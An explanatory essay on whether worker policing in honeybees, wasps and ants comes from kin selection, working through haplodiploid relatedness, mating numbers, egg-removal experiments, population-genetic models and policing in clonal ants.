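# Is worker policing a product of kin selection or an alternative to it?

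## Worker reproduction, relatedness and the question about policing

In colonies of bees, wasps and ants, one or a few females, the queens, lay most of the eggs. The other females, the workers, build and guard the nest, collect food and feed the young. Most workers never reproduce, although in many species they have working ovaries. In some of these species, workers destroy other workers' eggs or attack the workers that lay them. Biologists call this worker policing. They have found it in honeybees and in several species of wasp and ant, but disagree about why it evolved.

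The problem is clearest in the honeybee, *Apis mellifera*. A queen mates with about ten males, so most of the workers in her hive are half-sisters. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), put the average relatedness between workers at 0.3, compared with 0.75 for full sisters. If workers hold back from breeding because they are helping close kin, they should hold back less when they are less closely related. Yet fewer than one honeybee worker in a thousand tries to lay eggs while the queen is alive. In bumblebees and stingless bees, whose queens usually mate with a single male, the workers are full sisters, and in some of those species workers' sons are common.

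Honeybee workers can lay eggs. When a colony loses its queen and fails to raise another, the workers start laying within about three weeks and rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out (Châline, 2004, *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*). The question is therefore why workers refrain from laying when they could.

### How an unmated worker can have sons

Bees, wasps and ants determine sex by haplodiploidy. Fertilised eggs, which have a set of chromosomes from each parent, become females, and unfertilised eggs, which have only the mother's set, become males. In honeybees, whether a female becomes a queen or a worker depends on how adult workers feed her as a larva.

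Honeybee workers cannot mate, so the eggs they lay are unfertilised and can only develop into males, called drones. The Cape honeybee of South Africa is an exception, since its workers can produce females without mating. In an ordinary hive, only the queen can produce daughters, but the queen or any worker can produce sons, so the conflict over worker reproduction is about who produces the males.

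Haplodiploidy also changes how closely family members are related. A female has two copies of each gene and passes on one of them at random. A male has only one copy of each gene and passes on his full set, so all his daughters get the same genes from him.

### Relatedness and the number of fathers

Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene. Any two honeybees have most of their genes in common because they belong to the same species, so relatedness counts only the extra similarity that comes from shared parents.

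The relatedness between two daughters of the same queen is the probability that, for a gene copy picked at random from one worker, her sister also inherited that copy.

- Half the time the copy came from the mother. She had two copies to give, so the chance that the sister got the same one is 1/2. This route contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- Half the time the copy came from the father. If the sister has the same father she certainly carries it, and if she has a different, unrelated father she is no likelier to carry it than any other bee. When n males have each fathered an equal share of the daughters, the chance of a common father is 1/n. This route contributes 1/2 × 1/n = 1/(2n).

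Relatedness between sisters is therefore

r = 1/4 + 1/(2n).

The average relatedness among a queen's daughters is 0.75 if she mates with one male, 0.5 with two males and 0.3 with ten. The second mate lowers relatedness by 0.25, and the next eight together lower it by only 0.2. Relatedness never falls below 0.25, however many males she mates with, because her daughters still share a mother.

Real fathers do not contribute equally, so biologists use the effective mating number, n, which is the number of equally successful fathers that would give the relatedness actually found among a queen's daughters. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each father's share of the daughters. If a queen mates with three males who father 80%, 10% and 10% of her daughters, the squares add up to 0.66, so n is about 1.5 and relatedness between sisters is about 0.58, compared with 0.42 if the three had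 contributed equally.

For honeybees the correction makes little difference. Châline gives an average of 13.8 mates and an effective number of 12.4, which puts relatedness at 0.29. The number of mates is unusually high. Châline's survey of earlier measurements gives averages of 1.02 for bumblebees, 1.06 for stingless bees and 1.43 for ants. Even *Vespula*, a genus of wasps known for multiple mating, averages 3.68.

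The same reasoning gives a worker's relatedness to males. She passes half of her genes to a son, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. Her relatedness to a brother, a son of the queen, is 0.25, because half of her own genes came from their mother and he has an even chance of having received any one of those. The number of fathers does not affect this figure, since a brother has no father. It does affect her relatedness to the sons of other workers, which is the starting point of the standard explanation of policing.

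Some of the literature uses a second scale, called regression relatedness, on which the values for males are twice as large. Ratnieks's lecture slides, *Male Production*, list values on both scales. A worker's relatedness is 1.0 to a son and 0.5 to a brother on the regression scale, and 0.5 and 0.25 on the "life for life" scale used here. On either scale, a worker is twice as related to her son as to her brother.

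### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

Sterile workers troubled Darwin, because an animal without offspring cannot hand down its traits directly. W. D. Hamilton supplied the usual answer in 1964. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread by causing its bearer to help relatives reproduce, even if the bearer reproduces less. Natural selection that works in this way, through a trait's effects on relatives who may carry the same genes, is kin selection. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which it favours a costly act of help:

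rb > c,

where c is the reproduction the helper gives up, b is the extra reproduction the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them.

A worker is related to her sons by 0.5 and to her brothers by 0.25, so giving up one son increases her inclusive fitness only if her work adds more than two brothers who would otherwise not have been reared. For sisters reared as young queens, the number needed depends on how often her mother mated. One full sister, related by 0.75, more than makes up for a lost son, but it takes two sisters in the honeybee, where their relatedness averages 0.3.

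Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. A childless worker would score zero if only offspring counted, but if her foraging lets the colony rear three more brothers than it would have reared without her, she scores 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A worker who rears one son and adds nothing else scores 0.5. The hundreds of brothers that the colony would have reared anyway do not count towards the forager's score.

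High relatedness between sisters, once seen as a complete explanation of insect societies, is a much weaker one than it seemed. Hamilton noticed that a female is more closely related to a full sister (0.75) than to her own daughter (0.5), and suggested that this was why sterile workers had evolved so many times in bees, wasps and ants. But a worker who helps her mother also rears brothers, to whom her relatedness is only 0.25. Trivers and Hare pointed out in 1976 that her average relatedness to equal numbers of sisters and brothers is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. In a honeybee hive with ten fathers, that average is below 0.28.

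A worker can lay an egg without giving up work altogether. If her egg replaces one of the queen's male eggs, and the colony rears as many males as before, she exchanges a brother for a son and gains 0.25 in relatedness, however many times the queen has mated. The biologist Thomas Seeley suggested in 1985 that the loss of work to the colony might be enough to stop workers from laying. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, thought this loss was probably too small compared with the benefit, so something else had to be making it not worthwhile for workers to lay.

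### Policing by queens and by workers

Either the queen or the workers can police, by eating the eggs that workers lay or attacking the workers that lay them. Queen policing is common in species with small colonies, such as bumblebees and *Polistes* paper wasps, where one female can monitor much of the nest. A honeybee queen could not do this in a hive of up to 50,000 workers. Ratnieks points out in the slides that worker policing has no such limit, because a larger colony has more workers to find eggs as well as more that might lay them.

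Attacking an egg-laying worker can stop her from laying again. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that in some ponerine ants, which tend to live in small colonies, the ovaries of a worker under attack may shrink. Egg eating leaves the layer unharmed and able to lay again, but she gets no sons from the eaten eggs. Both are enforcement, meaning behaviour that evolved at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour by others.

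### How egg eating came to light in the honeybee

The theory of worker policing came before the observations. C. K. Starr proposed in 1984 that workers might gain by stopping one another from breeding, and Francis Ratnieks developed the idea into a genetic model in 1988. Ratnieks named the behaviour by analogy with policing in human society.

Biologists already had good evidence that few workers' sons grow up. Kirk Visscher had bred colonies in which a drone's body colour could show that it was a worker's son. The queen carried two copies of a recessive gene for pale colour, so all her sons were pale. She had mated only with males of normal colour, so her workers carried one copy each and half of their sons had the normal colour. After examining thousands of drones, Visscher estimated that about one in a thousand was a worker's son. But counting adults cannot show whether workers rarely lay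 eggs or their eggs rarely survive.

Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested egg survival directly. They took queen-laid male eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. Using forceps, they moved both kinds into neighbouring drone cells on a single comb, then placed the comb between two frames of brood in a third hive, the "discriminator" colony. The comb sat above a queen excluder, a grid that lets workers through but blocks the larger queen, so workers must have removed any eggs that went missing. The experimenters counted the remaining eggs at intervals.

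Within an hour, workers had removed many of the worker-laid eggs, while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies in the study removed worker-laid eggs preferentially. Visscher later wrote that workers in these experiments let fewer than one in a hundred worker-laid eggs develop. Once eggs hatched, workers treated the larvae from both kinds alike.

*Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (Kärcher and Ratnieks, 2014) reports that in earlier experiments of this type, about 98% of worker-laid eggs and about 50% of queen-laid eggs were lost. Policing would be very wasteful if it really destroyed half of the queen's eggs, but much of that loss seems to come from the procedure. When Kärcher and Ratnieks left queen-laid eggs where the queen had put them, workers removed only 9.6% of those in drone cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells over two days of the three-day egg stage. The forceps experiments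 are therefore good evidence that workers tell the two kinds of egg apart, but they don't reliably show how many queen-laid eggs workers destroy by mistake.

Most of the discriminator colonies in these experiments were unrelated to the eggs, so the bees must have been responding to a general difference between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs rather than sparing their own brothers in particular. Châline thinks the difference is probably a chemical mark that the queen leaves on her eggs.

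In 1996 Visscher studied what happens to worker-laid eggs in undisturbed hives, which experiments that move eggs by hand cannot show. He chose four colonies in which the queen and most of her workers had different forms of an enzyme. A newly laid egg contains only its mother's form, so the enzyme identifies many of the eggs that the queen did not lay. Visscher put empty drone comb into the hives and collected nearly 2,000 eggs laid there. After correcting for workers whose enzyme matched the queen's, he estimated that workers had laid 2.75% of the eggs collected after two hours and 0.29% of those collected after sixteen.

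To estimate what share of male eggs workers had laid before any were removed, Visscher measured how fast worker-laid eggs disappear. He placed 92 of them in two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. They disappeared at a steady rate of about 2.6% a minute, so half were gone in under half an hour. Using this rate, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of all male eggs, though the data are compatible with anything from 4% to 14%. The estimate depends heavily on the removal rate, which differs between studies, and Visscher warned against taking it as exact.

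Even so, the gap between the 7% of male eggs that honeybee workers lay and the 0.1% of adult males that are their sons is far too large to be measurement error. Visscher estimated that only about one worker in ten thousand lays eggs, or three or four bees in a hive of the size he studied. Nearly all workers refrain from laying, and they remove almost all the eggs laid by the few that don't.

Honeybee workers' restraint thus seems to be enforced rather than based on kinship, since a worker gains so little by laying eggs. But the egg eating also needs an evolutionary explanation, and the standard one is that it favours the males most closely related to the policing workers. This raises the question of whether policing is an alternative to kin selection or a product of it.

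## How multiple mating gives workers a reason to police

When a honeybee worker eats an egg that another worker laid, one of the queen's sons normally takes its place, because the queen can lay more than enough male eggs. The policing worker has in effect exchanged another worker's son for a son of the queen. This increases her inclusive fitness if she is more closely related to the queen's son than to the other worker's son, and that depends on how many males the queen mated with.

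### Brothers and nephews

The queen's sons are a worker's brothers, and her relatedness to them is 0.25 however often the queen mated. Other workers' sons are her nephews. A nephew has no father, so all his genes come from his mother, who passes on half of hers. A worker's relatedness to him is therefore half of her relatedness to his mother. Halving the formula for sisters, 1/4 + 1/(2n), gives

r(nephew) = 1/8 + 1/(4n).

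| Effective mating number (n) | Own sons | Other workers' sons | Queen's sons | Gain from replacing a nephew with a brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.25 | +0.042 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

Workers gain by policing when the colony has more than two fathers, because they are then more closely related to their brothers than to their nephews. With one father, they are more closely related to their nephews and lose by policing. The last column shows the relatedness benefit of policing, which equals 1/8 − 1/(4n). This benefit cannot exceed 0.125, and it is already 0.104 in the honeybee, which has an effective mating number of about 12.

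The preference switches because brothers have no father. A worker's relatedness to a nephew is 1/8 through the queen plus 1/(4n) through the worker's own father, where n is the number of fathers in the colony. Her relatedness to a brother is 1/4, all of it through the queen. A brother is therefore more likely than a nephew to carry the genes she got from her mother, but he cannot inherit the ones she got from her father. Those can reach the colony's males only through workers' sons. If all the workers have the same father, this route adds 1/4 to her relatedness to nephews, which more than offsets the 1/8 shortfall through the queen. If there are ten fathers, it adds only 1/40, which is too little to offset it.

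These figures are averages over all the other workers. On the scale used here, Ratnieks gives a relatedness of 0.375 to a full sister's son and 0.125 to a half-sister's son. In a hive with ten equal fathers, one in ten of a worker's nestmates is her full sister, so the average is 0.15. A worker who could recognise her full sisters' eggs would do better to spare them, whatever the number of fathers, so the argument for policing assumes that workers treat all worker-laid eggs alike.

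### Two mates are not enough

If a queen mates with exactly two males and they father equal numbers of daughters, her workers are equally related to brothers and nephews, so relatedness gives them no reason to police or to refrain. The condition under which relatedness favors policing is often stated carelessly. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give it as a queen mated to "two or more males", while Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, correctly give it as more than two.

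If a queen mates with two males, her workers will usually still be more related to nephews than to brothers, because the males rarely father equal shares of her daughters. If one fathers 60% of the daughters and the other 40%, the effective mating number is 1.92 and a worker's relatedness to nephews is 0.255, slightly above her relatedness of 0.25 to brothers. Even three mates are too few if one fathers 80% of the daughters, as in the earlier example.

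The arithmetic mean number of mates per queen can also mislead. If half the queens mate once and half mate with four males, workers' average relatedness to nephews is 0.375 in the first half and 0.1875 in the second, or 0.28 overall. A gene that made workers police in every colony would then on average favour the less related males, even though the mean of 2.5 mates looks high enough to favour policing. Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues, in *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp*, therefore summarise mating numbers with the harmonic mean, which is 1.6 in this example. Their table lists a value of 1.90 for the common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*, whose workers do police, although the relatedness benefit at that value is practically zero.

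### From Starr's suggestion to a gene for policing

Starr's 1984 review had already argued that workers "should prefer that the queen lay all the male eggs" when her promiscuity, defined in the same way as the effective mating number, exceeds two. He concluded that workers should then interfere with one another's reproduction. Seeley made a similar argument in his 1985 book on honeybee ecology. Both compared degrees of relatedness, but neither worked out whether a gene for such interference would spread.

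Michał Woyciechowski and Adam Łomnicki did a calculation of that kind in 1987, considering both dominant and recessive genes that affect how workers behave (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, *Evolution of worker policing*, 2016). They found that workers should rear other workers' sons if the queen mates once and only the queen's sons if she mates more than twice. If she mates exactly twice, neither is favored. Ratnieks's 1988 model followed a dominant allele, or gene variant, that makes workers police. It gave the same threshold, but Ratnieks also let policing change the number of offspring a colony rears, which can shift the result.

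Suppose that a new allele makes any worker who carries it eat other workers' eggs, and that this policing changes whose sons the colony rears but not how many offspring it rears in total. While the allele is rare, almost every colony with it inherited it from just one parent.

- If the queen carries one copy, half of her workers police. Half of her own sons carry the allele, but only a quarter of her workers' sons do. Each time a queen's son replaces a worker's son, the chance that the male carries the allele rises by 1/4.
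- If one of the n fathers carried it, 1/n of the workers police. None of the queen's sons carry the allele, but a fraction 1/(2n) of the workers' sons do. Each replacement now lowers the chance by 1/(2n).

Policing therefore helps the allele in colonies where the queen carries it and harms it in colonies where a father did. A queen has two copies of each gene and each of her n mates has one, so if the allele is equally common in both sexes, these colonies occur in the ratio 2 to n. Multiplying the effect of one replacement by the relative number of colonies gives a gain of 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 and a loss of n × 1/(2n) = 1/2. Since these are equal, whether the allele spreads depends on how many replacements the police make in each case, and so on how many police there are. Half the workers police when the allele came from the queen, and 1/n of them do when it came from a father. The allele therefore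 spreads if 1/2 is greater than 1/n, which is true when the queen has more than two mates.

If queens mate only once, every worker polices in a colony whose father carries the policing allele. Policing in these colonies hinders the allele's spread more than policing in other colonies helps it. If queens mate with several males, a smaller share of workers police in the colonies where policing hinders the allele.

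Olejarz and colleagues derived exact conditions for any number of matings. If policing has no effect on colony output, their condition for a rare dominant allele is the same as the comparison above, in which the queen must produce a larger share of the males when half the workers police than when 1/n of them do. A recessive allele has the same threshold. They also studied a non-policing mutant in a population where all workers police. The mutant can spread if queens mate once but not if they mate three times.

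They also point out that neither of the two early genetic models mentions inclusive fitness, and conclude that biologists are wrong to present policing as a confirmation of inclusive fitness theory. They are right that the 1987 and 1988 models used standard population genetics. But the allele spreads in those models because policing workers shift reproduction towards males who are more likely to carry it, which is kin selection as defined in the previous section, however one counts the copies of the allele.

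### When a destroyed egg is not fully replaced

The table assumes that each worker-laid male who dies makes room for exactly one son of the queen. Frank (2003) relaxes this assumption in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*. In one of the paper's models, the queen would have *K* sons if no workers laid eggs. Each worker's son who survives policing displaces *a* of the queen's sons, where *a* is typically less than one. If *M* workers' sons survive, the queen has *K* − *aM* sons.

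Selection then favours more policing when

a × r(queen's sons) > r(workers' sons).

Frank's coefficients are 1/2 for the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2n) for workers' sons. These are twice the values in the table above because Frank uses regression relatedness alone, while the table multiplies it by reproductive value, which is how much an individual of that sex contributes to later generations. In these species, a male's reproductive value is half a female's. Both sides of the condition concern males, so halving them makes no difference. If a = 1, policing spreads when n is greater than 2, as before.

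If a is smaller, the queen must mate more often. Rearranging the condition gives

a > 1/2 + 1/n.

If destroying ten of the workers' sons makes room for only eight of the queen's, a is 0.8 and the effective mating number must exceed 3.3. If a is 0.5 or less, no mating number is high enough, because a worker's relatedness to the average nephew is always more than half her relatedness to a brother. For a honeybee queen with ten mates, the condition holds as long as a is above 0.6, so the argument works for honeybees even if replacement is far from perfect. For a species with an effective mating number of 2.5, a must be above 0.9, so the argument works only if replacement is nearly complete.

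This model assumes that policing doesn't benefit the colony as a whole. Policing transfers reproduction from workers to the queen, and it spreads only if the policing workers are sufficiently more related to the queen's sons than to workers' sons. (Frank separately models costly policing that benefits the whole group.) The model also leaves out effects on the sex ratio by assuming that the queen and workers compete only over who produces the males.

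### Why low relatedness alone is not a reason to police

Low relatedness between workers gives them a reason to police only if it makes them less closely related to their nephews than to their brothers. In a colony with one queen, more fathers mean both lower relatedness and a stronger reason to police, so low relatedness works as a rule of thumb for when workers police. The rule can fail in colonies with several queens.

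Extra queens also lower the average relatedness between workers. Hammond, Bruford and Bourke, in *Male parentage does not vary with colony kin structure*, give the standard condition for such colonies. If a colony has N queens, each mated once, and the relatedness between the queens is G, the non-laying workers gain from letting others reproduce as long as

N < 1 + 1/G.

Workers gain from policing above that number. If the queens are unrelated, G is zero and the right-hand side is infinite, so workers never gain from policing, however many queens there are.

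The following table uses the relatedness formulas behind this condition, and assumes that all queens contribute equally.

| Colony | Average relatedness between workers | Workers' sons | Queens' sons | Does relatedness favour policing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One queen, one mate | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | No |
| One queen, ten mates | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Four unrelated queens, one mate each | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | No |
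| Four queens who are full sisters, one mate each | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Yes |

Workers in the colony with four unrelated queens are less related to one another than honeybee workers are, yet relatedness gives them no reason to police. A worker is unrelated to both the other queens' sons and the sons of those queens' daughters, so replacing one with the other does not benefit her. Among her own mother's descendants, she is more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers, as in any family with a single father.

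If the queens are sisters, the workers are more closely related to one another and do have a reason to police. A worker is twice as related to the sons of another queen, her aunt, as to the sons of that aunt's daughters, who are a generation further away. With enough related queens (three or more if they are full sisters), this difference outweighs her preference for nephews over brothers within her own mother's family.

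Hammond and colleagues measured these relationships in the ant *Leptothorax acervorum*, in a Norfolk population where some colonies have one queen and others have several related ones. A male gets all his genes from his mother, so workers' relatedness to the possible mothers predicts which males they should favour. In colonies with one queen, workers were much more closely related to one another (0.71) than to the queen (0.42), so relatedness gave them no reason to police. In colonies with several queens, the two values were almost identical (0.28 and 0.27), so workers should be indifferent. Yet workers produced fewer than 5% of the males in both kinds of colony. Hammond and colleagues suspect that worker reproduction harms the colony too much, so even a correct comparison of relatedness need not predict who produces the males.

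The same comparison gives a different answer in species where males have fathers as well as mothers. There, as Ratnieks and Wenseleers note, an individual's relatedness is 0.5 to both her full siblings and her own offspring. Her relatedness to a full sibling's offspring is 0.25, if the sibling's mate is unrelated to her. If her mother has n mates, her average relatedness is 1/4 + 1/(4n) to siblings and half that to siblings' offspring. She is always twice as related to siblings as to nephews and nieces, so a helper would gain from replacing her siblings' young with her mother's even if her mother mated only once.

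The mating threshold is therefore specific to haplodiploidy. In a species where both sexes have two parents, more mating would weaken the case for policing. Replacing a nephew or niece with a sibling raises a helper's relatedness to the young by 0.25 if her mother mated once, but by only 0.14 if her mother mated with ten males. The reason to police depends on how much more closely related the helper is to one set of young than to the other. Lower relatedness widens that difference in the honeybee but narrows it when both sexes have two parents.

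### Why workers lay eggs and eat each other's

Multiple mating doesn't give a worker a reason to give up her own sons. Her relatedness to them is 0.5 whatever the mating number, higher than to brothers or nephews. When the effective mating number passes two, she becomes more closely related to her brothers than to the average nephew. In a hive with ten fathers, a worker gains 0.25 in relatedness when a son of her own replaces a brother and loses 0.10, on average, when another worker's son does, so she does best if she is the only worker who reproduces.

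Since this is true of every worker, the worker that lays an egg has a strong interest in its survival, while thousands of others would on average gain from its removal. The queen would also gain, since she is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to her workers' sons by 0.25. This would be true even if she had mated only once, but then her workers would have no reason based on relatedness to help her.

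In Frank's model, which includes egg laying as well as policing, policing need not make workers stop laying. Selection favours laying whenever a worker's own son is worth more to her than the fraction of a brother he displaces, which is always the case. This condition does not depend on the share of eggs that the police eat. If they eat 98 out of every 100, the layer's two surviving sons displace at most two brothers, so she still gains, because egg laying itself has no drawback in the model. Woyciechowski and Łomnicki had concluded that multiple mating should favour workers who do not reproduce. In Frank's model it favours only the policing, and workers would keep laying eggs that other workers eat unless laying had some drawback of its own, such as the work a laying worker leaves undone.

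## Reasons to police when relatedness gives none

European hornet workers police one another's eggs, although their queens have an effective mating number of only 1.11. At that number, a worker's relatedness is 0.35 to the average nephew and 0.25 to a brother, so each brother that replaces a nephew is less related to her by 0.1. *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing* (Foster and Ratnieks, 2001) lists the hornet among several species whose workers kill males more closely related to them than the males they spare.

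Some other benefit must outweigh that loss. Biologists have proposed that policing lets the colony rear more young, that it gives workers more sisters, that it removes eggs of little value, and that it removes the rivals of workers who lay eggs themselves. These explanations differ in who gains, so they have different implications for kin selection.

### Higher colony output

A worker who is more closely related to nephews than to brothers can still gain by policing if her colony then rears more young in total. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, call this the efficiency hypothesis and argue that biologists largely ignored it, which helped the relatedness explanation become the accepted one.

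Laying eggs takes workers away from other tasks. Brunner (2010), in *Regulation of worker reproduction in ants*, notes that workers who reproduce usually do little or nothing useful for the colony, and that fighting over who reproduces uses energy that could go into the colony's upkeep. Policing recovers these losses only if it makes workers stop laying. Ratnieks's 1988 model assumed smaller benefits. Workers already inspect the brood when they clean cells and keep the young warm, and eating an egg returns some of the food that went into it. But policing workers also destroy potential young, spend time searching and sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake.

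If the queen has mated once, Frank's condition from the previous section becomes a > 1.5, so each worker's son that dies must make room for more than 1.5 of the queen's sons. Extra young queens count for more, because a worker gains 0.75 when the colony rears one more full sister as a queen and loses only 0.125 when a brother replaces a nephew. One extra sister therefore makes up for six replacements. The queen and all the workers share this gain because they are all related to the extra young.

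### How much output has to change

Olejarz and colleagues worked out how the two effects combine. In their model, a mutation makes workers police slightly more, which changes the queen's share of the males and the number of young that the colony rears, but not its sex ratio. Selection favours the mutation if

(n − 2)P′R + 2(2 + n + nP)R′ > 0.

- *n* is the number of males each queen mates with, who all father equal shares of her daughters.
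- *P* is the proportion of the colony's males that are the queen's sons, and *P′* is the rate at which it rises as policing intensifies.
- *R* is the colony's output of young queens and males, and *R′* is the rate at which output changes as policing intensifies. *R′* is negative if policing does the colony more harm than good.

The first term is the effect of replacing workers' sons with the queen's. It is negative when the queen has fewer than two mates, zero when she has two, and positive when she has more. The second term is the effect on the colony's output. With two mates, only the second term remains, so selection favours whatever makes the colony more productive, whether the males are the queen's sons or the workers'.

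Suppose the queen produces half of the males, so that P = 0.5. With one mate the condition becomes 7R′ > P′R, so if extra policing raises her share from 50% to 51%, output must rise by more than 0.01/7, or about 0.14%. With ten mates the condition is 8P′R + 34R′ > 0, and output may fall by up to 0.08/34, or about 0.24%. In a colony that rears 1,000 young queens and 1,000 males, the extra policing replaces ten nephews with ten brothers. If the queen mated once, the workers gain only if the colony also rears at least three more young. If she mated ten times, they gain even if it rears up to four fewer.

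Olejarz and colleagues conclude that "minute" changes in output can start or stop the evolution of policing. That is true of a single small step, but the effects of successive steps add up. The last column of the table shows the result of applying their condition repeatedly until the queen produces all the males.

| Mates per queen | Break-even change in output as the queen's share goes from 50% to 51% | Break-even change as it goes from 50% to 100% in small steps |
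|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.14% | +6.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.08% | −3.4% |
| 10 | −0.24% | −9.8% |

For complete policing to evolve gradually under a singly mated queen, the colony must end up about 7% more productive, which is not minute.

A mutation with a large effect can spread with a much smaller benefit to colony output. In one of the paper's examples, the queen mates once and produces 99% of the males if half the workers police and all of them if every worker does. Policing then spreads if output is 0.1% higher with half the workers policing and 0.31% higher with all of them. The share of males she produced before the mutation doesn't affect these figures. Replacing a worker's son with a queen's son harms the policing allele by 1/2 when the father carries it and helps it by only 1/4 when the queen does, but carrier queens are twice as common as carrier fathers. The effects therefore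 cancel, except that one more male in a hundred is replaced in the father's case, because all the workers police rather than half. So the benefit needed depends heavily on whether policing evolved in one large step or many small ones, which is unknown.

### The same condition from relatedness

Olejarz and colleagues derived their condition by tracking gene frequencies. They argue that inclusive fitness theory is unsuited to the problem because it assumes that each worker makes a separate, additive contribution to the reproduction of others. For small changes in policing, though, inclusive fitness theory gives the same condition.

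Foster and Ratnieks value each kind of offspring by multiplying a worker's regression relatedness by the offspring's reproductive value. In the single-mating example, regression relatedness is 0.75 to sisters, 0.5 to brothers and 0.75 to nephews. When workers produce half of the males, a male's reproductive value is two thirds of a female's. One young queen and one average male are then together worth 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.625, or 1.167, to a worker. Replacing a nephew with a brother in one of every hundred males lowers the pair's average value by 0.01 × 2/3 × 0.25, or 0.00167, which is 0.14%, the same figure as before. The same calculation in symbols reproduces the inequality for any number of mates.

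A small increase in colony output is enough to favour policing, because the increase applies to all the young, including sisters, while replacing workers' sons with the queen's sons affects only a few of the males. The extra young add to a worker's inclusive fitness only in proportion to her relatedness to them.

The objection is stronger for large mutations, whose effects a single additive rule cannot describe. Their effects on output and on the queen's share multiply instead of adding, and the condition for policing to spread while rare differs from the condition for it to persist once common. For instance, if colonies in which half the workers police do almost as well as those in which all do, an allele for not policing can survive alongside the policing allele.

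### When single mating favours policing and multiple mating does not

In the small-change condition, selection always favours policing more easily when queens have more mates, provided that *P*, *R* and their rates of change stay the same. Large mutations can reverse this. While the allele is rare, half the workers police if the queen carries it, and 1/*n* of them police if one of her *n* mates does. A colony's output at full policing therefore affects the allele's spread only if queens mate once.

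In a hypothetical colony, the queen produces 98% of the males when a third of the workers police, 99% when half do and 100% when all do. Colony output is 0.3% below normal when a third or half of the workers police, but 1.2% above normal when all do. Under the paper's conditions, policing invades if queens mate once but not if they mate two or three times.

This requires output to fall and then rise as the number of police increases. If output only rises, policing invades under double and triple mating whenever it invades under single mating. If output only falls, policing can invade only under triple mating, if at all. If output rises and then falls, the pattern cannot reverse for a rare policing allele either, but established policing can be stable under single mating and unstable under double and triple mating.

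Olejarz and colleagues suggest that output might dip because a few police destroy eggs without deterring anyone, while a large number might be noticeable enough for other workers to stop laying and go back to raising the queen's young. But this requires workers to adjust their laying to the policing around them, a response that Olejarz and colleagues call unlikely elsewhere in the paper. They also say that reliable data on how policing affects output are hard to find. Until someone measures a curve of this shape, the reversal remains a mathematical possibility.

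### Policing among clones

Clonal ants make it possible to study policing without differences in relatedness. In *Platythyrea punctata*, unmated workers lay eggs that develop into females genetically identical to their mother. Usually one worker per colony lays all the eggs. If the colony is a pure clone, every worker is equally related to all the offspring, her own included, so she has no genetic reason to care who lays.

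Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003), in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*, found that workers still police. They split colonies in two, which left one half without an egg-layer until a new one established herself, and then reunited the halves. Workers attacked the surplus egg-layers, which kept the number of reproducing workers low. In a second experiment, adding brood to colonies did not increase the number of young they reared. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that policing can make the group more efficient, presumably because a colony cannot rear the brood of more than one layer. The second experiment shows that extra eggs bring little benefit, but not how much output a colony would lose without the attacks.

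Brunner repeated the splitting experiment with six colonies of 45 to 59 ants, in which genetic tests had found no variation within any colony. New egg-layers generally appeared after 5 to 15 days. When Brunner reunited the halves, workers bit, dragged and stung, and in four of the six colonies they attacked the egg-layers significantly more often than they attacked other ants. Of 172 non-laying workers, 49 attacked an egg-layer. Brunner then removed the old and new egg-layers and waited for replacements. New eggs appeared within two or three days, and the workers that had been most aggressive had the most developed ovaries.

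In most species this fighting would look like workers competing for their own chance to breed. In a clone they have nothing to gain, since a nestmate's daughters carry the same genes as their own. Brunner suggests that the fights may ensure that the most fertile ant takes over, which would benefit the whole colony. The other suggestion is that colonies are not always clones. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013), in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, point out that *P. punctata* colonies often fuse, and that mixed colonies police more. Ants from a uniform colony may therefore behave in a way that evolved partly in mixed ones.

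The usual way of getting workers to lay, splitting a colony and later reuniting it, may also provoke some of the fighting. Brunner compared it with temporarily removing the queen in *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, an ant with a single, singly mated queen. Nestmates attacked the new egg-layers much more severely after a reunion than after the queen's return. Splitting separates high-ranking workers from low-ranking ones, so some of the fighting after a reunion may be over rank.

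Teseo and colleagues found a cleaner case in another clonal ant, *Cerapachys biroi*, without splitting any colonies. Average relatedness within its colonies is 0.99, and they have no dominance hierarchy. The ants alternate between about 18 days of laying eggs and 16 days of foraging for the larvae. The presence of larvae shuts down the adults' ovaries, but a few workers' ovaries stay active. Nestmates drag these workers out of the nest, pin them down by the legs and often kill them over hours or even days.

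About one ant in twenty belongs to a more fertile type with four to six egg tubes instead of two. Over 13 months, 92.5% of the 201 dissected victims were of this type, while 93.4% of the 198 attackers had only two tubes. About 85% of the attacks happened in the foraging phase, when no ant should be laying eggs. In eight colonies, victims, attackers and other ants had identical genetic markers. In two more colonies, the ants differed by a single allele, which was no more common among the victims.

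The attackers were the ants least able to lay, so they were probably not attacking to improve their own chances of reproducing. Teseo and colleagues conclude that policing keeps the colony's breeding cycle synchronised. However, they did not compare the output of colonies with and without policing. They infer that the cycle is valuable largely because it has persisted even though ants that ignored it could lay more eggs. They also allow that policing might have begun in a sexually reproducing ancestor, where relatives did have conflicting interests.

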